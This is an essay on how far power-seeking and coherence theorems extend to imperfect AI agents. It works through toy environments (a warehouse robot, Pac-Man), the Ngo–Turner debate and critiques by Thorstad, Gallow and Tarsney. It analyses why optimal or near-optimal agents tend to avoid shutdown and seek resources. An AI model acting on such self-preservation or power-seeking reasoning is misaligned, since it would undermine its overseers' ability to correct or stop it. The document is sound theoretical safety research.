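# How close to optimal an agent must be for power-seeking and coherence theorems to apply

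## Perfect agents, imperfect agents and the question between them

Power-seeking theorems and coherence theorems are mathematical results about ideally rational agents. Power-seeking theorems concern agents that always choose the best available action. For most goals, such agents do best by keeping their options open and staying switched on. Coherence theorems concern agents whose preferences are consistent, and they show that a trader can take money from an agent whose preferences conflict. People who worry about advanced AI have used both kinds of theorem in their arguments. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, counts coherence arguments among the reasons to expect a somewhat goal-directed AI system to become more so over time.

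No real agent, whether a person or a trained neural network, is perfect in either sense. A theorem about perfect agents implies nothing by itself about an agent that makes a few mistakes. Its conclusions might weaken gradually as an agent gets worse, or they might fail as soon as the agent makes one mistake. To ask which happens, we need a way to measure how far an agent is from perfect, and there are several.

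### A robot in a loading bay

The power-seeking theorems use the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for being in each state, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state. That chance depends only on the present state and the action.

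A simple example is a robot with three states. It earns 1 per time step in the loading bay, 0.9 among the shelves, and 0 when switched off. It starts in the bay. It can move between the bay and the shelves, and it can switch itself off from either place, but off is a terminal state, so no action leads out of it.

A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later reward counting for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value. For a policy π, a reward function R and a starting state s₀, the value is

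V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved.

With γ at 0.9, a robot that stays in the bay forever gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. A robot that walks straight to the shelves and stays there gets 1 for the first step and 0.9 for each later step before discounting, which gives a discounted total of 9.1. A robot that switches itself off at once gets 1.

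Staying in the bay has a value of 10, the highest possible for this reward function, so it is the optimal policy. Regret is the value an agent loses compared with the optimal policy. The robot's regret is 0 if it stays in the bay, 0.9 if it lives among the shelves and 9 if it switches off. A policy is ε-optimal if its regret, measured from the starting state, is at most ε. If ε is 1, living among the shelves is ε-optimal but switching off is not.

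We can also measure the loss from a single choice. If the robot visits the shelves for one step, comes back and never strays again, it gets 9.91, so the detour loses 0.09. Switching off loses 9, because no later choice can make up for it. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the best alternative of the kind under discussion. In the bay, the gap for shutdown is a hundred times the gap for a detour. Much of the hope that theorems about perfect agents also apply to imperfect ones depends on gaps like these.

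*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. When the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, optimal policies also tend to avoid shutdown.

The arguments about consistency usually use a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. According to these arguments, an agent that cannot be money-pumped must have preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and so must choose as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

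### Four ways of falling short

An imperfect agent can be ε-optimal, meaning that its total value falls short of the optimum by at most some small ε. It can make random errors, with a small chance at each choice of picking an action other than the best one. It can perform well on the inputs it usually meets but do anything at all on the rest, which is a natural worry about any system that learned from examples. Or it can be slightly exploitable, so that a trader who knows its preferences can make a riskless profit from it, but only a small one.

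These are four different properties, and a few variants of the robot show that none of them guarantees any other.

- Add a corner of the floor that pays nothing, and make the time part of the robot's state. A robot that works in the bay for 100 steps and then stands in the corner forever has a regret of 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. Its loss of value is tiny. Yet over a run of 10,000 steps it makes the wrong choice 99% of the time, on what are for it the usual inputs, and there is nothing random about it.
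- Another robot stays in the bay but bumps its off switch in 1% of steps. Its random errors are small. At γ = 0.9 they cost it about 0.8 out of 10, but at γ = 0.99, where a perfect robot would get 100, they cost it half of everything. It also fails in the most ordinary state there is.
- Suppose that one run in a hundred begins at an alarm panel, where pressing the wrong button costs 1,000. A robot that is flawless in the bay and always presses the wrong button does well on its usual inputs. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, as much as a whole ordinary run is worth, and at the panel its error rate is 100%.
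- A robot that is optimal in every one of these states may still prefer a red battery to a blue one, a blue one to a green one and a green one to a red one, and pay a cent for each swap. As long as no trader walks into the bay, this oddity costs it nothing. A trader who did walk in could have all its savings.
- Finally, a robot may prefer being off to being in the bay, and the bay to the shelves, and never waver. No trader can pump it. It switches itself off at the first opportunity, every time, for a regret of 9.

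Evidence about one kind of shortfall from optimality doesn't automatically carry over to another. A developer who has tested a system on typical inputs can't conclude from those tests that a theorem about ε-optimal agents applies, because a single rare, high-loss state can make the regret arbitrarily large without showing up in the tests.

### Optimal for what?

The robot that wants to be off fails according to the reward table but fully achieves its own goal. Regret is meaningful only relative to a goal, which for a trained agent could be either the reward its developers used in training or whatever goal the agent came to hold as a result.

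In 2022 Alex Turner, who had led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued that textbooks misdescribe training when they say reinforcement learning builds agents that maximize reward. He had in mind policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to act, and those were presumably about trash. If the robot later works out that the button changes how it thinks, then on Turner's account it has no obvious reason to seize the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of putting trash in the can.

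There are proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually reach the optimal policy for the training reward. Turner argued that their conditions fail outside small problems, because a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon wreck itself, so real learners don't explore that way. Selecting for high reward also doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people, who mostly want other things. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects scores as well as one that heads for the goal.

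The pseudonymous writer gwern, whose objection is behind the online question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Even with policy-gradient training, this could happen if the network learns an internal procedure that plans for reward. Turner has since come to consider reward-seeking more likely than before, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset, a possibility he had missed in 2022. I think a modest version of Turner's argument, a point about inference, still holds.

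Training an agent on a reward does not by itself make the agent nearly optimal for that reward, or make it want the reward. It takes experiments to find out whether either is true of a particular system.

Measuring an agent against its own goal raises a different problem, because any agent is optimal if the goal can be chosen after watching its behaviour. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner pointed out that humanity trivially maximizes an objective that assigns 1 to the history that actually happens and 0 to every other. Such an objective exists for any agent, so the claim that an agent is nearly optimal for its own goal is meaningless without independent evidence of what the goal is, such as what the agent represents internally or how it behaves in new situations.

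### The exchange between Ngo and Turner

Turner and colleagues knew their theorems covered only perfect agents. They wrote that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal in complex environments, but that they expected the key conclusions to generalize. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted in an online exchange with Turner that optimal policies were worth thinking about at all.

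Ngo's opening example was the optimal policy for a human, meaning the arrangement of neurons that would maximise reproductive fitness. Such a human would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what actual humans do. Turner replied that behaviour at the optimum is still worth understanding because developers do train agents with algorithms that provably converge to it, though Turner granted that the proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious work. Turner also argued that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice needs to explain why. Real agents ultimately call for a theory of ε-optimal behaviour, Turner said, but it makes sense to start with the optimal case because it is strictly easier to analyse.

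Ngo was not persuaded by the move to ε-optimal behaviour. He replied that theorizing about it is more useful than theorizing about optimal behaviour "by roughly ϵ", meaning hardly at all. If the optimal policy for anything like the real world is absurdly complex and takes infinite computation to find, then an agent very close to optimal is just as unrealistic, and real agents are nowhere near either. Ngo also denied that one has to understand optimal behaviour before drawing conclusions about real agents. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet he could say with confidence that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

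Turner compared the optimal agent to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that one corrects later. Ngo thought it simplified the wrong thing. In Ngo's view, a table that lists the right move for every state is a cheat sheet, which differs from skill even if the two look alike in very simple games. A skilled agent has to handle situations that no table lists, using limited computation, and the idealization removes both of these constraints.

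Turner's best reply, to my mind the part of the exchange that matters most for imperfect agents, drops the optimum and keeps the comparison.

Suppose that shutdown is a single terminal state and that most goals are better served in other states. To have a reason to avoid shutdown, an agent only needs to find one policy that beats being off, even if it isn't the best policy, and for most goals that is easy. Similarly, someone who can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game can still predict that he won't let himself be checkmated in two moves. Turner also sketched a way to make this idea precise by taking any algorithm, optimal or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and measuring the share of reward functions for which that policy does a given thing.

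Ngo still had two doubts at the end of the discussion. First, instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to adopt the same means, concerns the goals an agent has learned, which are distinct from the rewards used to train it. Second, the goals that networks learn may look nothing like a random draw from the space of reward functions. For example, it may be easy to train networks to follow rules but hard to train them to plan for outcomes, in which case they could score well on almost any reward without seeking power.

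Turner later added a note to the thread conceding that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that failing to listen had made Turner's own work much less impactful. Turner still found the theorems interesting as results about the goals an agent plans with internally, though not about optimal policies for a training reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that trained agents need not be even approximately reward-optimal, and studied retargetability instead. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if permuting its goal parameter can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

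Ngo's objection is strongest against predicting the details of an agent's behaviour from the optimum. It is weaker against the argument about shutdown, which needs only that staying on is worth much more than switching off and that the agent is competent enough to recognise this. For the robot in the bay, staying on is worth 9 more than switching off, so a robot whose total loss is at most 1 can't switch off at the start. The same limit does allow it to spend its whole life among the shelves, though. If its reward were 0.1 a step in the bay instead of 1, and 0.09 among the shelves, switching off at once would lose it only 0.9, so a robot with the same limit could do it.

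## Proofs about exactly optimal agents: the power-seeking theorems

How much the robot loses by switching itself off depends on its reward function, so a theorem about agents in general can't assume a particular one. Turner and colleagues therefore held the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and asked what the optimal policy does for most reward functions.

### What an agent can do, and what that is worth

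The first step separates what an agent can do from what it wants. The visit distribution of a policy is a list with one number for each state: how many steps the agent can expect to spend there, with later steps discounted by γ as before. For the robot in the loading bay, with γ at 0.9 and the states in the order bay, shelves, off, three of these lists are:

- (10, 0, 0) if it stays in the bay
- (1, 9, 0) if it moves to the shelves for good
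- (1, 0, 9) if it switches itself off at once

A policy's value is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, this gives 10, 9.1 and 1, the same values as before. The lists contain no rewards, so the full set of them describes the robot's options whatever its goal is.

An optimal agent never needs some of these options. The robot could alternate between the bay and the shelves forever, but if one gives more reward, it does better to go there and stay. No reward function makes alternating the single best policy. Turner and colleagues call such a policy dominated, and their results can ignore it. This step already assumes exact optimality, since a careless robot might well alternate.

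They then define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the value of the optimal policy starting from s, and E is the average over some collection of reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays off, so its average reward is 1/2, which is the off state's POWER. A robot in the bay can pick the best of three states and stay there. The best of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the bay's POWER is 3/4. An action seeks POWER compared with another action if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

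Optimality is built into this definition, because V* is what the agent would get if it found the best policy for every reward function in the collection. (An appendix to the paper tries out a version for agents that don't.)

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only one reward function, and it gives reward only for being off, the off state has the maximum possible POWER. To claim that optimal agents "tend" to seek power, Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "tend" that didn't depend on guessing which goals are likely.

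The power-seeking theorems define "most" reward functions using orbits. An orbit is the set of reward functions produced by permuting, in every possible way, which states get which rewards. For example, the robot's rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 have six arrangements, and these six reward functions form an orbit. One action is optimal at least as often as another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make only the first action optimal as make only the second optimal.

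This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. The paper's stronger results add that the converse fails, so in some orbits the split strictly favors the first action.

The count also treats optimality as all or nothing, so an action that is better than the alternative by a billionth counts as much as one that is better by a billion.

### Keeping options open and avoiding a single end

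Proposition 6.9 of the paper covers an agent at a fork. In the main example, the agent can go left or right, each way leads to two rooms, and the agent can't come back to the fork. On the right, it can stay in either room. On the left, it can stay in only one, and if it visits the other it has to go straight back to the first.

The agent's options on the right include a copy of its options on the left, with each left-hand room swapped for its right-hand counterpart, plus the option of settling in the second room. So going right is optimal for most reward functions, at every discount rate, and it also seeks more POWER for most of them. With uniformly random rewards and γ at 0.9, the room on the right has a POWER of 0.67 and the one on the left about 0.59.

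The proposition requires an exact, step-for-step copy, which few realistic environments contain. Theorem 6.13 has a weaker requirement because it covers agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. No finite stretch of time affects that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. Turner and colleagues describe an ending by the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of endings contains a copy of another, even if the routes to the two sets differ, and no other worthwhile ending overlaps with either set. Then for most reward functions, the best ending lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one.

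Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent could stay forever. If there are at least two other such states, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the given one. For example, an average-optimal robot tends not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room, though it may well pass through. An agent can't leave a terminal state, such as shutdown, so a policy that tends not to end up there must also tend not to enter it.

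Even so, seeking POWER and acting optimally can require different actions. In a small environment in the paper, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. This can happen because POWER depends on how good the best outcome is on average, not on how often an action is optimal. Seeking POWER and acting optimally agree when the actions lead to separate sets of endings and one set contains a copy of the other.

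### Pac-Man and the six permutations

In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues kept the game's rules but dropped its scoring. In the position they discuss, the player dies at once by going left and can reach thousands of endings by going any other way, so the corollary implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left. The "game over" screen shows the final position, so dying somewhere else counts as a different terminal state. Many of the thousands of endings are later deaths of this kind, so the result shows only a tendency to avoid dying immediately.

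A version with three endings is small enough to write out in full. The player can die, or stay alive and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Let the utilities be 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximizes utility then chooses death. These are the six members of the orbit:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | A maximizer picks | Best living outcome minus death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
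| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | +5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | +5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | +10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | +10 |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. The reason is simply that the 10 can land on any of three outcomes, and the player is alive in two of them. (Agents that choose by some other rule can give different counts.)

The theorem does not use the last column. It gives the number of reward functions that favour survival, but not how strongly they favour it. For an agent that is only ε-optimal, the last column is the one that matters, just as the size of the rewards mattered for the robot.

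### How the proof works

The proof pairs each reward function that favours the small set of options with a different one that favours the large set. In the Pac-Man example, it swaps the utilities of death and cherry in the two rows where death is best. The row (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0), and (10, 0, 5) becomes (0, 10, 5), so the cherry is best in both new rows. Two different rows can't turn into the same row, because swapping back recovers the original. So the player survives in at least as many rows as it dies in. The player also survives in the two remaining rows, where the apple is at 10, so it survives in a majority of rows.

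The general argument has the same form. Let A be the small set of options and B the large one. Write V_A(r) for the best value an agent can get from A when the rewards are r, and let φ be the swap that turns every option in A into an option in B. If A is strictly better than B under r, then

V_A(φr) ≤ V_B(r) < V_A(r) ≤ V_B(φr).

The middle inequality is the assumption that A is better. For the last one, notice that swapping the options and the rewards together changes nothing. The best option in A under r is worth exactly as much as its copy in B under φr, and B may contain something better still. The first inequality is the same reasoning run backwards. Comparing the two ends of the chain, B is strictly better than A under φr. (A further condition makes sure that the swap doesn't disturb options outside A and B.)

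The proof depends on exact optimality in the step from "B contains a copy of A" to "B is worth at least as much as A". Extra options never hurt an agent that always takes the best one, but they can easily hurt an agent that chooses badly when it has many.

The chain also shows that the partner φr favours B by at least as much as r favours A, which the final count leaves out. The proof therefore never pairs a strong preference for dying with a weak preference for surviving. But if r favours A only slightly, φr may favour B only slightly too, so the proof gives no minimum margin to compare with an agent's error.

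Turner and colleagues left suboptimal policies to future work, along with partially observable environments and sets of endings that are only "almost similar". The theorem needs exact copies, so if a door in one of two otherwise identical rooms sticks one time in a hundred, the proof doesn't apply, even to a perfect agent. They also left open how far the results about average reward carry over to agents that discount the future slightly. The paper's remark that optimal agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

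### Objections that apply to perfect agents too

Some philosophers object to the theorems over which goals an agent has and how to count them. These objections don't depend on the agent making mistakes, so they apply equally to a better optimizer. As an agent becomes more competent, it follows its own row of the Pac-Man table more faithfully but stays in the same row, so an agent whose row has death at 10 dies more reliably.

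One objection is that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside it, the agent can move from any state to any other, and each state is something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. The Pac-Man example can be changed in the same way. If the game has four death screens and a dead player can choose among them, the best outcome is a death screen in 480 of the 720 permutations of six different utilities.

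Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, we could easily remove the danger by telling them about it. If instead a sophisticated agent would treat counting sheep there as much the same as being off, then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, which the original argument about shutdown relied on.

I think the best reply is to accept the second option and explain why the original count was still reasonable. People mostly train AI systems to affect things outside the system, such as whether a program runs or a parcel arrives. Goals of that kind assign different values to many of the futures in which the system keeps working, but almost the same value to every sheep. This reply is plausible, but it relies on a premise about the goals of trained systems, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. The first option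 wouldn't help developers much either, because an agent that preferred Dreamland to everything else would go there at the first opportunity and do no work.

Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent maximizes its own values, and what it would do if someone shuffled them doesn't directly affect its behaviour. The number of permutations that favour a behaviour would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values, but Thorstad doubts this. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 was not close to having those values swapped. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime.

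Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to arise in practice, and that designers try to specify good reward functions, but replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. A defender can add that the result is worrying even if training doesn't shuffle values at random, as long as many of the small ways of getting a goal wrong give the agent a reason to stay switched on. That may be true, but it is a claim about training, and counting permutations can't establish it. I think Thorstad is right about this.

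Thorstad also points out that the theorems are far from showing that a catastrophe would occur. An agent has POWER if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to save the whales. Concluding that such agents would permanently disempower humanity requires a separate argument that they would want that much power and would accept its effects on people. Turner and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and wrote that they had no formal understanding of when POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

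#### Random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses probabilities instead of permutations. It considers a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random. How much the agent desires each way the world could turn out has the same expected value, is equally likely to be above or below that value by any given amount, and is independent of how much it desires the others. The agent can also care about how an outcome comes about. It might prefer calculating digits of π to stopping to use humanity's atoms for something else.

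In any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, provided they differ in their expected consequences. With three actions available, it has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. So if the decision is whether to seize power, with no further choices afterwards, randomness gives no reason to expect one choice over the other.

A bias does appear once the agent faces a series of decisions. Suppose that each day, through a long list of prizes, it can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is best only if it beats every later one, so the agent will probably wait. This is much the same effect as in Proposition 6.9. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, a bias towards keeping its present desires. None of these is a general bias towards survival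 or resources.

In one of Gallow's cases, the agent can either end the game alive or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing allows more possible plans than ending the game does, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Turner and colleagues could accept this. Their results are about options, and survival matters to them only because an agent that has been shut off has no options. Outside invented games, an agent rarely has to give up all later choices to stay safe. Gallow also warns that the most likely action may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever say either. This warning is fair for comparisons between two actions out of many, but it doesn't apply to Corollary 6.14, which compares one ending with all the others combined.

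Discussing a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, Gallow identified the random draw as the place to object to the argument and asked objectors which distribution they would use instead. Independence looks like the weakest assumption, since an agent that wants a future full of paperclips presumably also wants the nearly identical future with one more paperclip. But replacing independence with something realistic would require knowing how real agents get their goals, and we can't determine that from how well they pursue them.

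#### Positions that no one can rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Being alive usually has this advantage over being dead, because a living agent can get roughly the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing.

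Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the rest equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

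With ten outcomes, an easy-to-please agent that values nine at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. A hard-to-please agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 expects about 0.11 from the first position and 0.25 from the second. Both agents optimize perfectly, but they prefer different positions. Counting permutations doesn't settle which position is better either, because the first position is better under every permutation of the first agent's goals and the second is better under every permutation of the second agent's goals. POWER assigns a number to each position only after someone chooses which reward functions to average over, and that choice determines which position scores higher.

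Tarsney replies that the gaps in the ranking matter less near the top. Being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is an advantage under nearly every goal, and an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to gain that ability. If future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that kind of power, the theorems are informative about them. If they have many rivals, even the strongest can't hope for anything close to it, and trying means giving up a lot, Tarsney expects the theorems to be relatively uninformative about what they will do.

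## Calculations of what a small loss of value permits

Under the power-seeking theorem, an option counts as optimal even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives. Applying the theorem to an agent that tolerates a small loss of value therefore requires knowing how much better the optimal options are.

In the Pac-Man table, the values of death and the best living outcome differ by 5 in four rows and by 10 in the other two. A player that never randomizes and accepts a loss of at most 4 chooses between life and death exactly as a perfect player would in all six rows. If it accepts a loss of up to 6, it has to stay alive only in the last two rows. It can either live or die in the other four, including the two where death is best.

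### What the action gap rules out

An ε-optimal agent can take the best alternative to an optimal action for certain only if the action gap, g, is at most ε.

An agent that randomizes can sometimes take an alternative that loses more than ε. If it takes the alternative with probability p and otherwise acts optimally, it loses pg on average, so p can be as high as ε/g. The robot in the loading bay loses 9 by switching off at the start, so with an ε of 1 it can do so with probability 1/9, or about 11%.

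It can also wait. Because of discounting, switching off after t steps loses only 9 × 0.9ᵗ, which drops below 1 at t = 21. The robot can therefore work perfectly for 21 steps and then switch itself off for good, with no randomness at all. (Mistakes in states that the agent seldom reaches are cheap for a similar reason.)

### Random goals and one way of being off

To see how much freedom a given ε allows across many goals, suppose an agent chooses once between shutdown and n outcomes in which it survives, and each outcome's reward, including shutdown's, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With n = 2, this is the three-ending version of Pac-Man with random utilities. An optimal agent shuts down only if shutdown has the highest of the n + 1 rewards, so with n = 2 it survives for two thirds of reward functions.

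Now let the agent accept a loss of up to ε, without randomizing for the moment. Let x be the reward for shutdown. The agent has to survive if some surviving outcome is worth more than x + ε. For x below 1 − ε, the chance that all n of them fall short is (x + ε)ⁿ. Adding up the remaining probability over x gives the share of reward functions that require survival:

∫ [1 − (x + ε)ⁿ] dx, from 0 to 1 − ε, = 1 − ε − (1 − εⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1).

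The agent has to shut down if all n surviving outcomes are worth less than x − ε. The share of reward functions that require this is

∫ (x − ε)ⁿ dx, from ε to 1, = (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

For the rest, the agent is free to do either. With n = 2 and ε = 0.1, survival is necessary for 56.7% of reward functions and shutdown for 24.3%, which leaves 19% free. Other values of n, with the same ε, give:

| Surviving outcomes | Must survive | Must shut down | Free |
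|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 24.3% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 80.9% | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| 100 | 89.0% | under 0.1% | 11.0% |

More options make survival necessary for more reward functions, because the best of many random rewards is usually close to 1. But no reward can exceed 1, so if shutdown is worth more than 1 − ε, no surviving outcome can beat it by more than ε. This happens for a share ε of reward functions, so survival can be necessary for at most 1 − ε of them, however many options there are. With n = 2, survival stops being necessary for a majority when ε reaches about 0.17. With n = 100, this happens near 0.49, and the threshold can't exceed 0.5 for any n. This limit exists because rewards are capped. If a few rare outcomes were worth vastly more than ordinary ones, the gap between the best option and shutdown would keep growing as options were added.

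As ε grows, goals that require survival increasingly outnumber goals that require shutdown. With n = 2, the ratio is (2 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 2 for a perfect agent, 2.3 when ε is 0.1 and 5 when ε is 0.5. But when ε is 0.5, three quarters of all goals require neither, so what agents do depends mostly on how they choose between the options their goals permit. If staying on takes some effort and agents with these goals avoid effort when they can, they will shut down.

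The worst case is worse if the agent can randomize. Suppose it shuts down as often as a loss of ε allows. Where survival leads by g > ε, it shuts down with probability ε/g. With n = 2 and ε = 0.1, it then shuts down about 61% of the time, averaged over reward functions, so survival is no longer guaranteed a majority.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis (2022), proves that if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another and is strictly more likely to be optimal, both comparisons still hold for ε-optimal agents for some ε above zero. Turner's definition of ε-optimality is stricter than the one above. It limits the average loss per step, and it applies from every state, so it excludes the robot that works for 21 steps and then quits.

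The POWER comparison between two states holds for ε-optimal agents if ε is smaller than the difference in POWER, because such an agent's expected value from a state is at most ε below the state's POWER. The bay has a POWER of 3/4 and the off state has a POWER of 1/2, so the comparison holds for any ε below 1/4.

The part about probability is weaker than it seems, because an action counts as ε-optimal for a goal if *some* ε-optimal policy takes it. In the example with two surviving outcomes, when ε is 0.1, survival is ε-optimal for 75.7% of goals and shutdown for 43.3%, since goals that permit either choice count towards both. When ε is 0.5, the figures are 95.8% and 79.2%, and most goals permit either choice. Survival is ε-optimal for more goals than shutdown at every ε below 1. Turner also proved that every policy is ε-optimal when ε equals the full range of rewards, and pointed out that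 an agent may choose among its permitted policies by a rule that makes it seek power less often. Because the ε in the theorem may be extremely small, Turner didn't consider the result very interesting in practice.

### Necessary power and helpful power

The random draw matters much less if an agent that is off can't achieve its goal at all. Suppose that the agent's value is its probability of success, that the best policy succeeds with probability v, and that a shut-down agent always fails. An ε-optimal agent then succeeds with probability at least v − ε, and since it must be on to succeed, it survives with at least that probability. If v is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, its probability of survival is at least 85%. The bound doesn't depend on counting outcomes or on any symmetry in the environment.

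If the agent has to decide about shutdown at the start, the earlier rule gives a slightly better guarantee. The gap is then v, so the agent can choose shutdown with probability at most 0.1/0.95, or 10.5%. The weaker guarantee of 85% allows for an agent that shuts itself down after discovering that its plan has failed. Even a perfect agent can do that, because shutting down at that point loses no value.

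The guarantee doesn't constrain the agent when even the best policy's chance of success is less than ε. For example, if the best policy succeeds only 8% of the time, an agent with an ε of 0.1 can give up immediately.

Staying on is necessary for most tasks that take time, but extra resources are often only helpful. Suppose a delivery robot succeeds 95% of the time if it first fetches a second battery and 90% of the time if it doesn't. With an ε of 0.1, it must succeed at least 85% of the time, so it must stay on at least that often, but it never has to fetch the battery. If the address were out of range of a single battery, the same minimum would apply to fetching the second one.

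Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would make agents more likely to achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue power, which people often conflate. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad won't rob a bank to get it, because other values count against doing so. An agent with a single goal and no scruples may also pass up useful power when that power is worth less to it than ε.

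The guarantee for necessary power holds only if ε measures lost probability of success. Discounted reward can behave very differently, as Singh and Yee warned in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). Suppose an agent gets 1 for reaching a place 50 steps away and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so an agent that never sets out is within 0.005 of optimal. At γ = 0.99, the same agent would lose about 0.6.

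### Mistakes at every step

An agent's loss of value accumulates from its mistakes rather than being fixed in advance at some ε. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a ruinous error, the chance of completing a 100-step plan is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of avoiding such an error falls below one half at the 69th step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a standard bound for an agent that learns by copying an expert. If the agent picks the wrong action with probability p at each of H steps, and each step is worth at most 1, it can lose up to about pH², though never more than H. H is squared because the agent has H chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can lose the value of all the remaining steps. With p at 1% and H at 100, the bound is 100, the most the agent could earn. An agent that earns nothing after its first mistake would lose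 about 37 on average. An agent with the same error rate that loses only 0.1 per mistake and then carries on as before would lose 0.1 on average.

An imperfect agent has a reason to avoid long plans for gaining power, because each extra step is another chance to make a ruinous error. If the chance of such an error is 1% per step, an agent that can reach its goal directly in 5 steps succeeds 95% of the time. If it first spends 95 steps gathering resources, its chance of success falls to 37%, so the longer plan is worth trying only if its outcome is about 2.6 times as valuable. POWER assumes perfect play, so it doesn't reflect this risk. Staying switched on often takes no extra steps, so an agent often lacks this reason to avoid it.

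Real errors are neither independent nor always ruinous. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which AI agents worked on programming, computer-use and scientific tasks. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Programming agents often recovered without noticing their mistakes, because feedback such as error messages put them back on track. Agents operating a computer tended to notice their mistakes but fail to recover.

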